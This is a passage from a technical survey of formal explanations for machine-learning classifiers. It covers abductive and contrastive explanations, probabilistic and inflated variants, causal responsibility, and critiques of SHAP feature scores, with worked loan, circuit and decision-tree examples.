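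Some of these numbers are inflated because the count treats the conditions as independent, although anyone over 30 is also over 25. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such connections can produce a huge number of redundant explanations. One person in Adult, a dataset about income, had more than 10²⁵ explanations in terms of conditions. But Adult has only 14 original features, and because no minimal set contains another, there can be at most 3,432 minimal sets of those features, which is still far too many to read.

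Explanations can also be long when measured in original features. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023), explanations for random forests contain on average 5.6 of 12 features on the paper's version of the Adult dataset, 18.9 of 57 on Spambase and 35.9 of 60 on a set of sonar readings.

### Two correct answers to one question

Suppose the bank approves the applicant with an income, a job and collateral. It tells the applicant that {income, collateral} explains the approval, and tells its own executive that {income, job} does. Both explanations are true, but the applicant may wrongly conclude that the job was irrelevant, and the executive may conclude the same about the collateral. In the majority example, someone who sees features 1 to 6 may likewise dismiss features 7 to 11, although all eleven play the same part.

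Whoever chooses the explanation can also influence which features the user sees. A deletion program tries removing each feature in turn and drops it if the remaining ones suffice. A bank that would rather not mention age can have the program try age first. The resulting explanation will still be correct, and it will leave out age unless every minimal explanation includes it.

### The smallest set

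An obvious rule is to show one of the smallest explanations. This cuts the median number of candidates from 10,387 to two on the recidivism trees, and from about 459 trillion to three on the lending trees. But it can still leave many candidates. For some MNIST images, Audemard and colleagues stopped counting at 10,000 smallest explanations, and in the majority example all 462 explanations are the same size.

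Choosing a smallest explanation hardly shortens what the user reads. In eleven of the twelve datasets with detailed results, the median size of a smallest explanation was the same as that of an explanation found by simple deletion. In the other dataset, it was one condition lower.

Finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so in theory it can take a long time. In practice, a MaxSAT solver found all the smallest explanations of most tree predictions in about a second or less.

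Researchers justify their preference for shorter explanations in different ways. Audemard and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, again define interpretability as succinctness. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, cite evidence about people. They cite two user studies and a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, from which they take a limit of nine features. Miller wrote about how many items people can remember or tell apart, not about explanations. The user studies are more relevant, and shortness is the only goal in this area for which researchers cite any such studies.

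### Ranking by preference or probability

Diagnosticians rank candidate diagnoses by probability, but explanations of a prediction cannot be ranked this way because every feature value in them is already known to be true. In *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis describe minimality as the usual substitute when the probabilities are unknown, because an explanation is at least as probable as one that makes the same assumptions and more. This reasoning only compares a set with its supersets, so it cannot be used to choose between {income, job} and {income, collateral}.

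A system could choose among minimal explanations by the probability that each applies to a randomly chosen instance. Cooper and Amgoud use an explanation's coverage, the set of instances it explains, to discard redundant explanations. If 60% of a bank's applicants have an income and a job, and 10% have an income and collateral, then {income, job} covers six times as many applicants as {income, collateral}. Showing {income, job} would favor the typical reason over the unusual one, which may suit a regulator better than an applicant whose case is unusual.

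An explanation can also be chosen according to preferences. Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, in *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, give each feature a weight and choose the explanation with the highest total. In their example, a tree refuses a loan to a client who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns less than 35K and has not repaid an earlier loan. The refusal has three abductive explanations, each consisting of the unpaid loan and two of the other three facts. The banker prefers not to mention age, since the client cannot change it, and sets the weights to 5 for the contract, 1 for age, 8 for income and 4 for the unpaid loan. The explanation without age has the highest total, 17, compared with 13 and 10 for the other two.

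In this example, the banker's weights remove age, which is exactly what a client who suspects discrimination would want to hear about. Adding up positive weights also favors longer explanations, but the example doesn't show this because all three explanations have the same length.

Bounia and colleagues say they had no preferences from real users, so they took weights from sources such as LIME, Anchors and word frequencies. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, use a logic-programming language that they find more flexible than SAT for expressing preferences, but someone still has to find out what users prefer.

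A short explanation can also fail because the user doesn't know the words. Coste-Marquis and Marquis imagine a patient with blurred vision whose doctor suspects Marfan syndrome, a term that means nothing to the patient. They derive whatever follows from the diagnosis and can be stated in words the patient knows. Here, the patient would learn that the disease is hereditary, that it explains the blurred vision, and that it is not myopia. This method, too, relies on an assumption about the patient, namely which words they know.

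### Features in every explanation, or in at least one

A program can summarize all the explanations instead of choosing one. A feature is **necessary** if it belongs to every abductive explanation and **relevant** if it belongs to at least one. For the applicant with an income, a job and collateral, income is necessary and all three features are relevant. For a decision tree, a program can find the necessary and relevant features in polynomial time without listing any explanations. For one MNIST image with 19,115,685 explanations, Audemard and colleagues found six necessary pixels and 94 relevant ones.

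With this summary, the bank could not hide the role of age, because age would appear among the relevant features. But the summary does not show how features combine. The necessary features are usually not sufficient by themselves. On the recidivism trees, the median number of necessary conditions was six, while a typical explanation had 14. There can also be too many relevant features to help the user, with a median of 226 conditions on the lending trees. In the majority example, no feature is necessary and all are relevant, so the summary does not show that any six features are sufficient.

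Between the two extremes, one can report the share of explanations that contain each feature, which *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) calls formal feature attribution. Audemard and colleagues base their case for summaries on the number and diversity of the explanations, not on tests with readers.

### Ranges instead of single values

Guarantees for exact values can be very narrow, as with the cardiac patient's count of 11,094. An **inflated explanation** widens each value to a set of values. Starting from an abductive explanation X, it gives every feature i in X a set Eᵢ that includes the instance's own value, such that

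∀x: (xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

and no Eᵢ can grow without breaking the guarantee. The program widens one feature at a time and asks the oracle after each step whether the prediction could now change.

Under the student-grade rule, a student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project has a final score of 8, which is a B. One abductive explanation is {quiz, project}. With the exam and homework marks free, the quiz mark can vary from 0 to 6.6, in steps of 0.2, without making an A possible. The project mark can vary from 7 to 8.8. The inflated explanation is therefore "a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8", which covers many students instead of a few.

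Computing an inflated explanation for random forests took 7.1 seconds on average across 38 datasets, and 144 seconds on average for the slowest dataset. Contrastive explanations can also be inflated, and Izza and colleagues prove that a form of the hitting-set duality still holds.

Inflation leaves the number of features unchanged and makes choosing an explanation harder. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when a + b is at least 10, where a and b lie between 0 and 10, and the instance has 8 for both. The only abductive explanation is {a, b}. If the program widens a first, it gets "a from 2 to 10 and b from 8 to 10". If it widens b first, the ranges are swapped. "Both at least 5" is also correct, as are infinitely many other pairs of ranges between these two extremes.

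In 2025 the same researchers proposed settling such cases with a **most general explanation**, whose ranges cover as much of the input space as possible. Here that is "both at least 5", which covers 25% of the possible inputs, compared with 16% for the other two. An explanation that covers more inputs may not cover more people, however, because real applicants or patients may cluster in one corner of the space. Izza and colleagues also treat it as self-evident that ranges give greater insight, which is plausible, but they did not ask anyone whether ranges helped them.

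### Guarantees with a probability

A further way to shorten explanations is to accept some exceptions. Given a threshold δ, a set S of features is sufficient with probability δ if

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) ≥ δ

The usual definition counts every combination of the free features' values as equally likely. With δ = 1, this is ordinary sufficiency. A minimal set that meets the condition is a **probabilistic explanation**. For the majority classifier, the probabilities are easy to work out:

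| Features fixed at "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Sets of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 462 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 462 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 330 |
| 3 | 85.5% | 165 |

A threshold of 95% shortens the explanation by one feature and still leaves 462 sets to choose from.

The reduction can be much larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 features that predicts class 1 if the weights of the features whose value is 1 add up to at least 1,250. One feature has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. If every feature is 1, guaranteeing class 1 takes 251 features, but the heavy feature alone is enough for class 1 with a probability above 99.9999%.

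In these examples, every fixed value supports the prediction. When some values count against it, fixing one more feature can lower the probability. For the applicant who has an income and a job but no collateral, fixing only the income gives a 75% probability of approval, because three of the four combinations of job and collateral lead to approval. Also fixing the lack of collateral lowers it to 50%, because approval then depends on the job alone. Fixing the job too raises it to 100%.

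This breaks deletion. Set δ to 70%, start with all three features fixed and try them in the order income, job, collateral:

1. Freeing the income gives 50%, so the program keeps it.
2. Freeing the job also gives 50%, so the program keeps it.
3. Freeing the collateral gives 100%, so the program drops it.

The result is {income, job}, but the job is now superfluous, since the income alone gives 75%. With ordinary explanations, a feature that the program has kept never becomes unnecessary. Here the job did, and removing it would take a second pass.

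Even repeated passes may stop too early. Suppose two independent sensors each read low, medium or high with equal probability, and an alarm sounds when exactly one of them reads medium. Both now read medium, so the alarm is silent. The probability of silence is 1 if both readings are fixed, 1/3 if only one is fixed, and 5/9 if neither is fixed. At a threshold of 50%, both readings can be removed together, but neither can be removed alone. The pair is therefore locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed from it, but it is not minimal.

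The hitting-set duality fails for the same reason. Its proof assumes that every set containing an explanation is sufficient, just as a weak fault model makes every superset of a diagnosis a diagnosis. At a 70% threshold, {income} is sufficient for the applicant without collateral, but {income, collateral} is not. The minimal sets therefore do not determine which other sets meet the threshold, and a program cannot recover those other sets by computing hitting sets.

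### The cost of computing them

A program can quickly find an ordinary abductive explanation for a decision tree, but finding a probabilistic explanation, which allows exceptions, is much harder. Subercaseaux and colleagues review the known results. On decision trees, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal probabilistic explanation, let alone a smallest one, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Even approximating the smallest size is hard. For neural networks, finding a smallest one is in a class of problems that combine search with counting, which today's solvers probably can't handle.

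Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, settle for locally minimal sets. On decision trees a program can count the exceptions exactly, path by path, and an explanation took about a hundredth of a second or less. At least 96% of the sets turned out to be minimal in the full sense. The table gives the average number of features for four of their seven datasets:

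| Dataset | 100% | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Chess positions | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Spambase | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Only on Spambase did giving up certainty shorten the explanations by half or more. On the letters it saved less than half a feature.

For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method that lets the threshold vary slightly. Their program scores each feature by how strongly its value supports the prediction, then adds features from the highest score down. It estimates the probability for each set it tests by sampling, and uses binary search to find how many features are needed to reach the threshold. Sampling is unreliable only when the true probability is almost exactly at the threshold, so the program picks its threshold at random from a narrow band around δ. With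 high probability, the resulting set is a smallest explanation for that threshold.

They justify the band by saying that a bank customer would not care whether an explanation holds for 95% of applicants or for 94.9997%. They may be right, but under their definition the figure is a share of possible inputs, all counted equally, and a customer who reads "95%" will probably take it as a share of applicants. If almost all applicants with an income also have a job, {income} secures approval for nearly all of them, not 75%. If most have neither a job nor collateral, it secures approval for only a minority.

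### Explaining the model's confidence

Many classifiers output a confidence score along with the class. An ordinary abductive explanation guarantees only the class, so an explanation of a near-certain prediction may also cover inputs that get the same class with very low confidence. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measure an explanation by the lowest confidence among all inputs that match it, and compute explanations that keep this minimum above a chosen threshold.

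Deletion still works here, unlike for probabilistic explanations. Fixing another feature can only remove matching inputs, so the lowest confidence among them cannot fall, whereas an average can rise or fall. Duality also holds, because the requirement amounts to an ordinary explanation of the statement "the class is c with at least this confidence".

Chagas and colleagues tested boosted trees on four datasets. The strictest threshold they used was 75% of the instance's own score, the number that the model converts into a confidence. The averages for predictions of the positive class were:

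| Dataset | Model's confidence | Ordinary explanation | With the strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (telescope data) | 84% | 59%, 3.5 features | 81%, 5.3 features |
| Adult | 87% | 58%, 4.9 features | 84%, 6.7 features |
| Mushroom | 99% | 62%, 3.3 features | 99%, 8.0 features |
| Spambase | 92% | 52%, 13.3 features | 89%, 19.1 features |

The percentages in the last two columns are guaranteed minimums, so ordinary explanations of confident predictions guarantee little more than 50% on Spambase. The explanations for Mushroom more than doubled in length. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest, but they measure it against all the features in the dataset.

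For between 1% and 34% of the instances, depending on the dataset and class, the program found an explanation of the same length with a higher guaranteed confidence. A program choosing among equally short explanations could use guaranteed confidence as a tiebreaker. This is the model's own confidence, though, and it can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Chagas and colleagues developed the method because they worried that ordinary explanations make people trust uncertain predictions too much, but they did not test this on users.

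## How much responsibility does each feature bear?

A prediction can have trillions of abductive explanations, and a user who sees only one of them may underrate the features it omits. Many programs avoid choosing one explanation by producing a feature attribution, which scores every feature by importance. One such score comes from the theory of actual causality, and a program can compute it directly from the minimal diagnoses.

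### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality covers claims about particular events, such as "Joe's smoking caused his cancer", rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The obvious test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it, but this fails when there is a backup. The applicant with an income, a job and collateral would still have got the loan without the job or without the collateral, because either one was enough alongside the income. By this test, neither contributed anything. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow some other changes before applying the test.

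For a classifier with yes-or-no features, the definitions are:

- A feature's value is a **counterfactual cause** of the class if changing it alone changes the class.
- It is an **actual cause** if there is a set of other features, called a **contingency set**, such that changing only those leaves the class as it was, but changing the value as well gives a different class.
- Its **responsibility** is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. A value that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0. (Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced this score in 2004.)

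The applicant's income is a counterfactual cause of the approval, so k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. The job is an actual cause with the contingency set {collateral}, since the bank would refuse an applicant who had lost both. The job and the collateral each have responsibility 1/2.

Someone has to decide which features may change. If nobody could alter the applicant's collateral, it cannot be in a contingency set. The job then has no contingency set, and its responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0.

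### Causes are members of minimal diagnoses

Bertossi connects these definitions to diagnosis. For any system with a weak fault model, a component is an actual cause of the contradiction exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and the rest of that diagnosis is a minimal contingency set for it. The rest of the diagnosis does not remove the contradiction until the component is added, which is what the definition of an actual cause requires. The component's responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it.

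The full adder has the minimal diagnoses {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. X1 therefore has a responsibility of 1, X2, A2 and O1 each have 1/2, and A1 has 0. These numbers are not probabilities. If each gate fails independently one time in a hundred, then before any observations a fault in X1 alone is 99 times as likely as a fault in exactly X2 and A2, yet A2 has half the responsibility of X1. Bertossi suggests using responsibility to identify the most relevant parts of a diagnosis, but a technician deciding which gate to replace would still want the probabilities.

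The restriction to weak fault models matters for classifiers, because Bertossi's version makes abnormal features flip. Suppose a machine runs if its power is on and, in addition, either its door is closed or someone has turned an override key. The power is off, the door is closed and nobody has turned the key. The only minimal diagnosis is {power}, because switching on the power starts the machine and no other change does so while the power is off. But if the power is switched on and the door opened, the machine stays idle until someone turns the key. By the definition above, the key is therefore an actual cause with a responsibility of 1/3, even though it is in no minimal diagnosis.

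This result is strange because switching on the power alone would have started the machine. The contingency set works only because opening the door cancels that effect. If the features in the set may take either value, instead of having to flip, then {power, door} can already start the machine and the key is no longer needed. Computing responsibility from the contrastive explanations is therefore safer than computing it by flipping features.

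### Where the idea came from

Before the connection between causes and diagnoses was applied to classifiers, Bertossi and Salimi (2015) used it in *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* to explain why a database gives a certain answer to a query. The components are the database's records, and the intervention is to delete them.

The following query about expenses has the same structure as one of their examples: has any manager approved a manager's claim? The database lists Ann, Bob and Cat as managers, and records that Ann approved a claim by Cat, Cat approved one of her own, and Bob approved one by Dan, who is not a manager. The answer is yes. Deleting the record that Cat is a manager changes the answer to no, so that record has a responsibility of 1. Deleting either Ann's or Cat's approval alone leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both changes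 it to no, so each approval has a responsibility of 1/2. The record that Ann is a manager also has a responsibility of 1/2, and the two records about Bob each have 0.

To turn this into a diagnosis problem, Bertossi and Salimi treat the answer "yes" as a fault and the records as components that may be abnormal. They prove that the same links between causes, minimal diagnoses and responsibility hold for records. Bertossi's 2026 proposition extends these links to weak fault models in general. The problem with the override key cannot arise in Bertossi and Salimi's setting, because deleting records cannot turn a "no" into a "yes" for the queries they consider.

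Finding the causes of an answer takes polynomial time in the size of the database. Deciding whether a record's responsibility exceeds a given bound is NP-complete for some queries, because it involves finding a smallest hitting set. Computing responsibility for classifiers is also intractable in general. For a decision tree, however, a program can list all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time and then find the smallest one that contains each feature.

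### Three scores for one prediction

Two other scores use the same minimal sets. One is formal feature attribution, the share of all abductive explanations that contain the feature. Cuartas Granada and colleagues recommend it as an "unbiased" measure because it uses every abductive explanation instead of favoring one. Computing it exactly requires counting them all.

The remaining score comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. If v(S) is what a group S, called a coalition, can win and there are m players, the **Shapley value** of player i is

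Sv(i) = Σ (|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not include i. To apply this to an explanation, let the features be the players and let v(S) be 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. The formula then has a simple meaning. Suppose we fix the features one by one in a random order. At some point the fixed features become sufficient, and the Shapley value of a feature is the probability that it is the one that makes them so. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure the power of voters.

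Take a classifier with four yes-or-no features, a, b, c and d, that predicts "yes" when two neighbors in this row are both "yes". For an input with four yeses, the abductive explanations are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, and the contrastive ones are {b, c}, {b, d} and {a, c}. The scores are:

| Feature | Responsibility | Share of abductive explanations | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
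| b | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| d | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

All four features have the same responsibility because each belongs to a contrastive explanation with two members. Changing a is enough to alter the prediction once c has changed, and changing d is enough once b has changed. Belonging to more contrastive explanations does not raise this score, so b and c, which belong to two each, score the same as a and d, which belong to one each.

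The shares are higher for b and c because each appears in two of the three reasons for the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the fraction of the 24 possible orders in which it completes a sufficient set. Feature a does so in four orders, those where only b or only b and d come before it. Feature b does so in eight. The Shapley values add up to 1 because exactly one feature completes the set in each order, but the other two columns add up to 2.

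*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proves that a feature's Shapley value is the same whether a coalition wins by being sufficient for the prediction or by being able to change it. This is because the feature that completes a sufficient set when features are fixed in one order is also the feature that first makes a change possible when they are freed in the reverse order. The share of explanations that contain a feature, however, can differ between the two kinds of explanation. For the applicant with an income, a job and collateral, income appears in all the abductive explanations but in only half of the contrastive ones.

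### What should a score measure?

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, tried to settle which score to use by listing properties that a good score should have. In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, the abductive explanations for the approval are {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}, and the contrastive explanations are {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}.

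| Feature | Responsibility | Share of abductive explanations | Shapley value | Biradar and colleagues' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| purpose | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| credit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1 |
| balance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1 |

Biradar and colleagues argue that credit is more relevant than age because it guarantees the loan by itself. Their index, in the last column, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature. They call it the "responsibility index" after Chockler and Halpern's score, which is confusing because that score uses the smallest contrastive explanation instead. A feature scores high on the index if it guarantees the loan alone or with few other features. Its causal responsibility is high if the loan would be lost by changing that feature and few or no others. Here, losing the good credit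 score doesn't change the decision unless two other features also change for the worse.

They also analyze two counting scores borrowed from research on voting. One counts the abductive explanations that contain a feature, which gives the same ranking as formal feature attribution. The other weights each of those explanations by 1 divided by its size, so shorter explanations count for more. Each of their three scores is the only one that satisfies its own list of requirements. Every list includes symmetry, which means that a feature's position in the input doesn't affect its score, and a score of 0 for any feature that appears in no abductive explanation.

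Some reasonable requirements for scoring features provably conflict. Suppose a feature's score may depend only on the abductive explanations that contain it, and the scores must always add up to 1. If {a} is the only explanation, a must get 1. If {a} and {b} are both explanations, a still gets 1, because the explanations containing it haven't changed. By symmetry b also gets 1, so the total is 2. Shapley values avoid this conflict because the value of a drops to 1/2 when {b} is also an explanation. Whether it should drop depends on whether the score is meant to measure how strong a reason the feature is or how much of the credit it deserves, and no axiom can settle that.

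### The case against SHAP

The most widely used feature attributions come from SHAP, a program that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It approximates Shapley values, but for a different game, in which the value of a coalition is the model's average output when the coalition's features keep their values and the others vary:

v(S) = E[κ(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S]

Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have argued since 2023 that these scores can mislead even when they are computed exactly. An irrelevant feature, meaning one that appears in no abductive explanation, can have a nonzero score and even outrank a relevant feature. A relevant feature can also have a score of 0.

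All of this happens in a decision tree that Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, adapted from a 2024 paper by Huang and Marques-Silva. It has four features that can be 0 or 1, and its classes are the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 8:

| x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| both 1 | anything | 1 |
| one is 1, the other 0 | anything | 0 |
| both 0 | x₃ = 0 | 4 |
| both 0 | x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0 | 8 |
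| both 0 | both 1 | 0 |

The input (1, 1, 1, 1) gets class 1. The only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ and x₄ are irrelevant. To find the SHAP score of x₁, we need the average output before and after fixing x₁ at 1, for each set of features that might already be fixed. We treat all inputs as equally likely.

| Already fixed | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
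| nothing | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/12 |
| x₃ | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1/12 |
| x₄ | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/12 |
| x₂, x₄ | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/12 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1/12 |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/4 |

The weighted changes add up to exactly 0, and x₂ also gets 0 because the tree treats x₁ and x₂ alike. Fixing x₄ changes the average in only two cases. The average falls from 1.25 to 0.75 when no other feature is fixed, and from 1.25 to 0.25 when only x₃ is. The score of x₄ is therefore −0.5/4 − 1/12, or about −0.21, and the score of x₃ is about −0.04. By absolute value, SHAP ranks these two irrelevant features above the two that determine the prediction.

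The cause is the inputs in which x₁ and x₂ are both 0. These inputs have little to do with the prediction, but their large class numbers affect the averages. Marques-Silva and colleagues chose those numbers so that the changes for x₁ and x₂ would cancel.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports the same misranking both in exact Shapley values and in the output of the SHAP program. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who proposed this use of Shapley values in 2010, took a score of 0 to mean that a feature has no influence on the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that such examples disprove that interpretation.

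A dishonest developer can exploit the averages. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a classifier that discriminates against real people but not on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Biradar and colleagues built such classifiers for COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, so that almost all predictions for real defendants depended only on race. LIME never placed race among the top three features of the classifier designed to evade it. SHAP placed race first for 42% of defendants, while the three scores based on abductive explanations did so for 87% to 95%. Biradar and colleagues' index singled out race less clearly than this suggests, because it allows ties and also placed each of two harmless decoy features first for about 61% of the same defendants.

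### Repairing the scores

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé and colleagues narrowed the fault to the choice of game. They proposed the game described above, in which a coalition wins if it is sufficient. A feature then scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant, and renumbering the classes doesn't change the scores. In the counterexample, x₁ and x₂ get 1/2 each and the other two features get 0.

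As a quicker repair, they also suggest running the ordinary SHAP program on a modified model that outputs 1 when an input gets the same class as the instance and 0 otherwise. They tested this on all 112 inputs of six small decision trees with known problems. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs with the original trees and for none with the modified models. But this repair gives no guarantee. For the idle machine, it scores the closed door −1/12 and the key 1/24, although only the power is relevant.

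Computing the fully repaired scores is NP-hard even for certain kinds of Boolean circuit whose standard SHAP scores a program can compute in polynomial time. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate the repaired scores with a program called nuSHAP, which draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient set. Checking sufficiency against the model itself would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample of inputs.

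A comparison of nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets measured how much their feature rankings overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top three features. The mean overlap was 0.84 for irises and 0.37 for the Adult income data, but only 0.05 for a dataset on insurance customers and 0 for handwritten digits. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) repeat these results in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and see "essentially no correlation" between the programs. That is fair for the digits but not for the irises. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, but was slower on the smallest datasets.

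Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP is misleading in almost all the tests, since nuSHAP is "guaranteed not to mislead". But the guarantee covers only the sample. The auditor in an earlier example had records of four loan decisions, in which everyone with a job or collateral got the loan. From these records, the repaired scores for the applicant with all three features are 1/2 for the job, 1/2 for the collateral and 0 for the income. The scores for the real classifier are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. So nuSHAP can give a score of 0 to the most important feature, which is the fault its developers criticize in SHAP. The risk is greatest when the sample is sparse, as it was for the digits, with about 2,900 sampled images of 784 pixels each. A low overlap between the two programs therefore doesn't show which one describes the model more accurately.

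### Can SHAP be defended?

The 2026 overview quotes a defense of SHAP which says that researchers have used it in discoveries published in leading journals and that more than 34,000 publications had cited the original paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues correctly reply that popularity cannot establish rigor.

A better defense is that SHAP correctly measures something different, namely how each feature's value shifts the model's expected output. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output. In the counterexample, the output is 1 and the average is 1.25, and the scores add up to −0.25. Someone who knew only that an input has x₄ = 1 should lower their estimate of the output from 1.25 to 0.75. For an auditor interested in such shifts, the SHAP score of x₄ is informative and a score of 0 would not be.

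The critics' standard is also open to question. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading when it disagrees with relevance, and the repaired scores are designed to agree with it. But relevance is all or nothing, so a feature that matters for one input in a billion is as relevant as one that matters for half of them.

Finally, the counterexamples are artificial. Few people would apply SHAP to arbitrary class numbers when they could apply it to the model's confidence. On an ordinary classifier, the SHAP scores may be sensible. For the applicant with an income, a job and collateral, they are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, which rank the features in the same order as the repaired scores.

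Marques-Silva and colleagues anticipated the last objection and built a model whose inputs and output are real numbers. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2. Otherwise, it is x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below 1/2 and x₂ + 1 if it is not. Both features range from −1/2 to 3/2. At the input (1, 1), only x₁ matters, but the SHAP scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. The same failure occurs in some continuous models. It therefore does not depend on arbitrary class numbers, though these models, like the tree, were built to produce it.

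On balance, the critics have shown that a SHAP score does not reliably measure whether a feature matters to a particular prediction, which is how many people read it, but not how often it fails to do this on the models people use. Measuring this would require exact scores for large models, which Létoffé and colleagues consider currently infeasible.

### What the numbers leave out

Even a score with every desirable property contains less information than the sets it is computed from. Suppose one prediction has the abductive explanations {a, b} and {c, d}, while another has {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {a, d}. In both cases every feature has a responsibility of 1/2, appears in half the abductive explanations and has a Shapley value of 1/4, so nobody could tell the two predictions apart from these scores. Yet fixing b and c guarantees only the second prediction, and changing a and d can alter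 only the first.

A list of feature scores may be enough for a user who wants to know which features to look at. But someone who wants to keep or reverse a decision needs to know which features work together, and a single contrastive explanation is more useful for that than a complete list of scores.

### When features cause one another

Another limitation of both the sets and the scores is that they treat features as if each could change without affecting the rest. In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), Beckers calls this assumption independence and says it "rarely holds".

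Beckers adapts an example in which a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal the applicant's initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 10,000 therefore has savings of 25,000 and falls short by 50,000. A contrastive explanation changes the income and keeps the savings fixed, so the income has to rise by more than 50,000. But a higher income also increases savings, so each extra unit of income adds 2.5 to the total, and a rise of just over 20,000 is enough.

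The same assumption affects claims about sufficiency. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. Calling the income and deposit sufficient relies on the savings following from them. An applicant who believed the two were sufficient might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan. An abductive explanation avoids this mistake because it must guarantee the outcome whatever values the other features take. For example, savings of 45,001 guarantee the loan at any income. Beckers proposes a compromise in which an explanation may rely on such links between features but must state which features the applicant must not change.

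Adding constraints on the possible inputs does not solve this problem. A constraint can express that everyone with a job has an income, but not that losing the job would take away the income. Bertossi likewise points out that a purely logical model does not distinguish causes from effects, but that a causal model does, using equations for how each variable depends on others. Beckers concedes that complete causal models are "notoriously hard to come by".

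Beckers considers feature attribution appropriate for questions about the model's own behavior, but not for deciding what to do in the world. In his example, people with savings above a million rent a safety deposit box, so a model trained on past decisions might learn to predict loan approval from the box. An explanation that names the box is correct about the model, and an auditor would want to see it. But it is absurd as advice to an applicant, because the bank does not grant loans to people for renting boxes.

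## Can the responsible components lie inside the model?

Reiter's components were the gates of a circuit, but in the explanations so far, the components are a classifier's input features. That suits a loan applicant, who cannot change the bank's classifier. A developer who has to correct the classifier may care more about its internal parts, such as neurons, or about the separate programs that make up a larger system. The definitions of conflict and diagnosis don't mention features, so they apply to these parts too, but applying them directly gives useless answers.

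### The output unit is always a diagnosis

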